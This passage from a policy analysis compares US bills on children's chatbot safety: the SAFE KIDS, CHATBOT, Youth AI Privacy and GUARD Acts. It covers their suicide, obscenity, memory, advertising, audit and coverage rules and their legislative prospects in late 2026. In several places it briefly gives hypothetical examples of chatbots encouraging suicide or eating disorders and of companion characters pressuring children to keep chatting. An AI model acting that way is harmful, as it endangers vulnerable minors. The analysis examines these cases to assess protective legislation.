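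The change on suicide could matter most. A chatbot that told a girl her family would be happier without her would be encouraging suicide, but it might not be helping her plan or attempt it. Curtis's list also doesn't mention cutting or starvation diets, and it omits the SAFE KIDS Act's bans on encouraging eating disorders and violence.

Curtis's office calls the suicide rule a prohibition, while the Senate Commerce Committee describes it as a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to prevent assistance with suicide. If the committee's description is right, the rule is easier to apply than the SAFE KIDS Act's ban on "knowingly or recklessly" offering a chatbot that generates harmful content. A company that tested thoroughly and fixed the failures it found would have a defense, even if its tests showed that a few bad replies were still possible.

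"Obscene" is a narrow legal category. For adults, it covers sexual material that appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive and has no serious value. Courts use a broader standard for material shown to minors, but a chatbot could still conduct a fairly sexual romance with a 13-year-old without producing anything obscene. The narrower rule would be easier to defend in court, but it would leave more of the conduct Megan Garcia described to the Senate outside the law.

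The trigger for alerting a parent seems broader in one way, since a boy who asks why his classmate killed himself might set it off although he is in no danger. But it might not cover a girl who says she won't need her winter coat next year, which could be a hint of suicide, because she hasn't asked about anything. Chatbots already handle such indirect signs badly.

According to Cruz's prepared remarks, the company would have to alert the parents of children and teenagers with family accounts. Every known user under 13 would have a family account, so the alerts could cover many more young children than under the SAFE KIDS Act, where a parent must first set up controls or link an account. A teenager's parent could instead consent to an ordinary account. The company would then know how to reach that parent but apparently wouldn't have to alert them. Congress could require alerts for both kinds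 of account, with an exception for children whose homes are dangerous.

### Which companies the CHATBOT Act would cover

Moving provisions into another bill can also change which companies they apply to. The U.S. Senate text of the CHATBOT Act, as introduced, covers only a website, service or app that provides a chatbot "as its primary function". That clearly includes ChatGPT and Character.AI, but the companies that own Instagram and Snapchat could argue that the primary function of those apps is social networking. If they succeeded, the bill wouldn't cover the apps' built-in chatbots. Technology companies sought a similar exemption in the states. The SAFE KIDS Act doesn't contain one.

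The introduced version also defines a user as someone who registers an account or creates a profile. A 12-year-old using a chatbot without logging in would not count as a user, but the SAFE KIDS Act would put him in the children's version. If the committee kept these two definitions in its substitute, the four adopted provisions would protect fewer children than they would in the original bill.

The same text probably explains the SAFE KIDS Act's puzzling exclusion of chatbots limited to "contextualized replies". The CHATBOT Act puts that phrase and "a narrow, specified purpose" in a single exclusion, followed by examples such as customer service and analyzing source material. The SAFE KIDS Act's drafters seem to have split this exclusion into parts and left one without examples. They could fix the problem by putting the parts back together.

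### Three similar rules in the Youth AI Privacy Act

Curtis's office says Markey's bill includes three more of his priorities: a ban on advertising to children through chatbots, limits on using children's data for targeting, and protection for whistleblowers. The details below come from the substitute in the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act*. The committee then added amendments to it by Cruz and Senators Ted Budd and Cynthia Lummis.

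Markey's advertising rule is better drafted than the one in the SAFE KIDS Act. It bars a company from configuring a chatbot to advertise to a known minor, so it wouldn't accidentally ban advertisements on YouTube. It also bars recommendations materially affected by a financial connection with the seller. A chatbot could still advise a 15-year-old on running shoes, but it couldn't put one brand first in return for payment.

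The substitute is also stricter about training. The SAFE KIDS Act would give parents a switch without specifying its default setting, while Markey's text would ban training on a known minor's personal data except to find and address risks of harm. That exception would let engineers use real conversations to improve a crisis detector, which the SAFE KIDS Act seems to forbid.

The whistleblower rule in Markey's bill protects anyone who reports a violation, no matter who receives the report. An engineer could go to a state attorney general, who isn't on the SAFE KIDS Act's list of recipients. But Markey's rule covers only violations of his own bill, which doesn't ban chatbots from encouraging anorexia, so an engineer who reported that might have no protection.

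The substitute made the notice requirement much weaker. It replaced a notice every 30 minutes with one at the start of each conversation and another when a user returns to it after at least 24 hours away. Many companion apps keep one continuous conversation with each character, so a child who never went 24 hours without writing to the same character would see the notice only once.

### The dispute over memory

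The committee's main debate on Markey's bill was over how long a chatbot could use what a minor had told it. The bill as introduced would have had the FTC set the limit, but the substitute set one itself. By default, a session would end three days after it started or 12 hours after the child's last message, whichever came first. The chatbot couldn't use personal data from earlier sessions. A parent could extend the limit to as long as 30 days.

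Suppose a girl talks to a chatbot from 4 p.m. to 9 p.m. on Monday. If she doesn't write again until Tuesday afternoon, the chatbot must start over. If she also sends a message at 7 a.m. every day, it may remember Monday's conversation until 4 p.m. on Thursday.

An amendment would have removed the 30-day cap. *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (Casper, 2026) reports that Markey defended the cap as "a reasonable guardrail against effectively having a permanent memory" and that the committee kept it. Privacy is a stronger reason for a limit than preventing dependence, since memory had little effect on attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

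The limit could also make a chatbot less safe. If a boy mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday and wrote on Friday that he was giving away his guitar, the chatbot couldn't use the first conversation to interpret the second. A child's age is also personal data, so the rule, read literally, would stop a company from adjusting the chatbot's replies to the age on an account unless it collected that age during the current session. Yet telling a chatbot that its user was a teenager cut failures sharply in the tests by Mock and colleagues. Congress should exempt age and signs of danger from the memory limit.

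The substitute also conflicts with the CHATBOT Act. The substitute allows a company to process a known minor's messages only to produce replies or to identify and address risks of harm. The CHATBOT Act as introduced would require companies to give parents with family accounts a full record of those messages and tools to analyze it. A company could argue that parental monitoring addresses risks of harm, but reconciling the two bills before Congress passes both would be safer.

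Finally, the substitute has no effective date, so its duties would begin on the day the president signed it. The CHATBOT Act gives companies a year to comply, and the SAFE KIDS Act gives them 180 days.

### What dropped out

Markey's substitute doesn't require risk assessments or independent audits. Neither requirement appears in Curtis's list of provisions adopted into the CHATBOT Act or in Cruz's description of the amended bill. Both committee bills also drop the presumption that every user is a child until an age check indicates otherwise. Markey's substitute and the CHATBOT Act as introduced apply when a company knows a user is a minor or when the circumstances fairly imply it, and both state that age verification is not required.

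This removes the SAFE KIDS Act's largest burden on adults, who would not have to scan their faces to ask a chatbot about a divorce. But it gives companies less reason to look for children who lie about their age. A 13-year-old who registers as 19 might get no protection unless her conversations revealed her age.

The SAFE KIDS Act's rule on auditors' income would have made its annual audits almost impossible to conduct, so losing them matters less than it might seem. The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report on compliance and on how well family accounts work within two years of the law taking effect. The report could help Congress revise the law, but it wouldn't provide a yearly test of each company's chatbot.

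Dropping the risk assessment is more serious. A company could comply with most of the remaining rules without testing how its chatbot replies to an anorexic 14-year-old. The duty to make reasonable efforts might lead it to test whether the chatbot helps with suicide or produces obscene content, but not to test for the many other harms the SAFE KIDS Act covers.

The ban on fostering dependence also seems to be gone from the CHATBOT Act, but part of the idea remains in Markey's bill. His substitute bans rewards for frequent use, most notifications, and typing bubbles that make a chatbot look like a person. These rules are much clearer than a ban on "inappropriate emotional dependence", and a company could follow them by removing the features. But they mostly concern the app rather than what the chatbot tells the child.

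The substitute bans output generated without a message from the user "or any form of solicitation of engagement from a user". This could mean only that a chatbot may not write first, or it could mean that a chatbot may not solicit engagement at all, which would cover a character that begs a child not to say goodbye. Congress could choose the broader meaning by putting the two rules in separate sentences.

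Markey's bill also lost a provision during the markup that let parents sue for actual and punitive damages. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that supports the bill, reported in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that the committee removed this right, which had been in the substitute. The SAFE KIDS Act never contained it.

Unlike the SAFE KIDS Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act includes funding for research. Markey's substitute would authorize $50 million a year from 2027 through 2030, or $200 million in total, to study how technology, including chatbots, affects children. Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill. The research could help fill the largest gap in the evidence on dependence, which is that the main trials included only adults.

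### Four approaches to chatbots

The SAFE KIDS Act puts most of the responsibility for protecting children on companies. The CHATBOT Act gives more of it to parents, and the GUARD Act would keep minors away from one kind of product. The table uses the CHATBOT Act as introduced and the GUARD Act as amended in committee.

| | SAFE KIDS Act | CHATBOT Act | GUARD Act | House KIDS Act's chatbot rules |
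|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age rule | Under 18, with age estimation for every account | Under 18, with stricter rules under 13 and no required age checks | Under 18, with age checks for companion chatbots | "Minor" generally means under 17 |
| Parents' role | Optional controls and crisis alerts | Family accounts under 13 and consent for teenagers | Small, because the ban applies to all minors | No family accounts |
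| Companion chatbots | Allowed, with limits on manipulation | Allowed with a family account or consent | Banned for minors | Allowed, with periodic reminders |
| Penalties | $1,000 or $10,000 per violation per user | Ordinary FTC penalties, plus state lawsuits | Criminal penalties for the worst conduct | FTC enforcement |

The House bill has the lightest rules. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists seven kinds of provision in the CHATBOT Act, six in the Youth AI Privacy Act, and only two in the House bill. One is a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. The count is crude because a strict audit and a one-line notice each count once, but the difference is large.

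The GUARD Act is the strictest toward companion apps and would have applied most directly to Sewell Setzer's conversations on Character.AI. After the April amendment, its age checks might not apply to ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used, unless ChatGPT counted as a companion. The GUARD Act would keep a shy 16-year-old off a companion app even if a parent thought it was helping, while the CHATBOT Act would let the parent decide.

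The Senate Commerce bills treat state law similarly. Markey's substitute, like the SAFE KIDS Act, preserves state laws that are at least as protective. The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and would let states give children greater protection. Gluck and Fryc's list of enacted measures, compiled before California passed Adam's Law, included 16 chatbot laws in 15 states.

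### Supporters and opponents

The CHATBOT Act has an unusually mixed coalition of supporters, including the American Counseling Association, the AI safety group Encode AI and several conservative organizations. The Association for Competitive Technology, an app developers' trade group, called the bill "a workable start" in *By Empowering Parents and Narrowly Defining the Tools Covered* (2026) but wanted it to override more state law.

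EPIC and more than a dozen other organizations urged the committee to pass the Youth AI Privacy Act, mainly for its limits on manipulative design, advertising and training. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which tested ChatGPT using fictional 13-year-old users, welcomed the committee's whole package. In *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* (2026), the center argued that no single bill would solve every problem and said it expected a Senate floor vote "soon".

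The largest industry opponent is the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. CCIA's *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026) argued that both chatbot bills would restrict lawful speech and replace parents' discretion with federal mandates based on "vague, inconsistent standards". The complaint about vagueness has some merit, as the memory rule shows. The complaint about parents is weak against the CHATBOT Act, because family accounts would give parents more control than most companies now offer. It is stronger against the consent requirement, because parents couldn't waive it for all chatbots at once.

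Some civil liberties groups object for different reasons. EFF, which had already opposed family accounts as invasive, wrote to the committee with concerns about both chatbot bills. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) would prefer a privacy law covering people of all ages and many kinds of online services (CADE, *CDT urges Senate to revise online child safety bills over constitutional concerns*, 2026). Such a law could protect a 40-year-old who tells a chatbot about his depression, but it wouldn't by itself stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to starve. Congress has also tried and failed for years to pass a general privacy law.

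### The dispute between the House and the Senate

The House and Senate disagree most publicly over KOSA rather than chatbots. The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. At the August markup, Senator Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead sponsor, called the House's new version "toothless" and said the Senate wouldn't accept it. In February 2026, 40 state attorneys general had also backed the Senate's KOSA and opposed a House version, according to Kelley Drye's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill* (2026).

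This could delay the chatbot provisions even if both chambers want them. The House put its chatbot rules in the same package as its version of KOSA, so accepting that package would mean the Senate also accepts a social media bill that Blackburn rejects. The Senate could pass the CHATBOT Act separately, but the House would then have to take up a bill stricter than its own.

Senate Republicans also disagree with each other about AI. On September 30 Cruz blocked Blackburn's attempt to pass a bill letting people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The episode shows how easily one senator can block the Senate's fastest route for passing a bill, and a senator who disliked family accounts could do the same to Cruz's bill.

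Congress could also attach the provisions to a larger bill that it feels it has to pass, such as one funding the government. This saves floor time, but it lets negotiators trade one provision for another. In June a coalition opposed efforts to tie a federal AI proposal to KOSA and a bill on app stores (Taxpayers Protection Alliance, *Coalition Warns KOSA and ASAA Would Endanger Privacy and Enable Censorship*, 2026). If negotiators revived that idea, supporters of the chatbot rules might have to accept limits on state AI laws in return.

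### Prospects in December 2026

As of early December 2026, neither the CHATBOT Act nor the Youth AI Privacy Act appears to have received a floor vote. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then will lapse, including the SAFE KIDS Act, both bills from the August markup, the GUARD Act and the package the House has already passed. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills under new numbers, and the committees would have to vote again.

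Congress is unlikely to pass the bill this year, with less than a month left. The Senate would have to find floor time or get every senator's agreement, and the House would have to approve the same text. A year-end package remains possible, but its negotiators would first have to settle the dispute over KOSA or leave KOSA out.

President Trump's position is also uncertain. In December 2025 he signed an executive order calling for a federal law that would override many state AI laws but not state child safety protections. That suggests he might accept a children's chatbot law that leaves stricter state rules in force, but it doesn't commit him to signing any of these bills.

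Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Cruz will then lose the Commerce Committee's chair, probably to Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat. The change could help provisions that the committee weakened or left out, such as independent audits and parents' right to sue. Senate Republicans will still be able to block most bills that lack 60 votes, and Trump can veto any that pass.

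Curtis's and Schiff's terms run until January 2031, so they can try again. They could correct the drafting of the SAFE KIDS Act and reintroduce it, but they would again need a committee chair to take it up. Working with Schatz and Cruz on a new CHATBOT Act might be faster. If they can add only one of the missing provisions, the risk assessment would be the best choice. It would require companies to test for harms that the narrower bill doesn't name, and it wouldn't depend on the FTC first creating a new profession of auditors.
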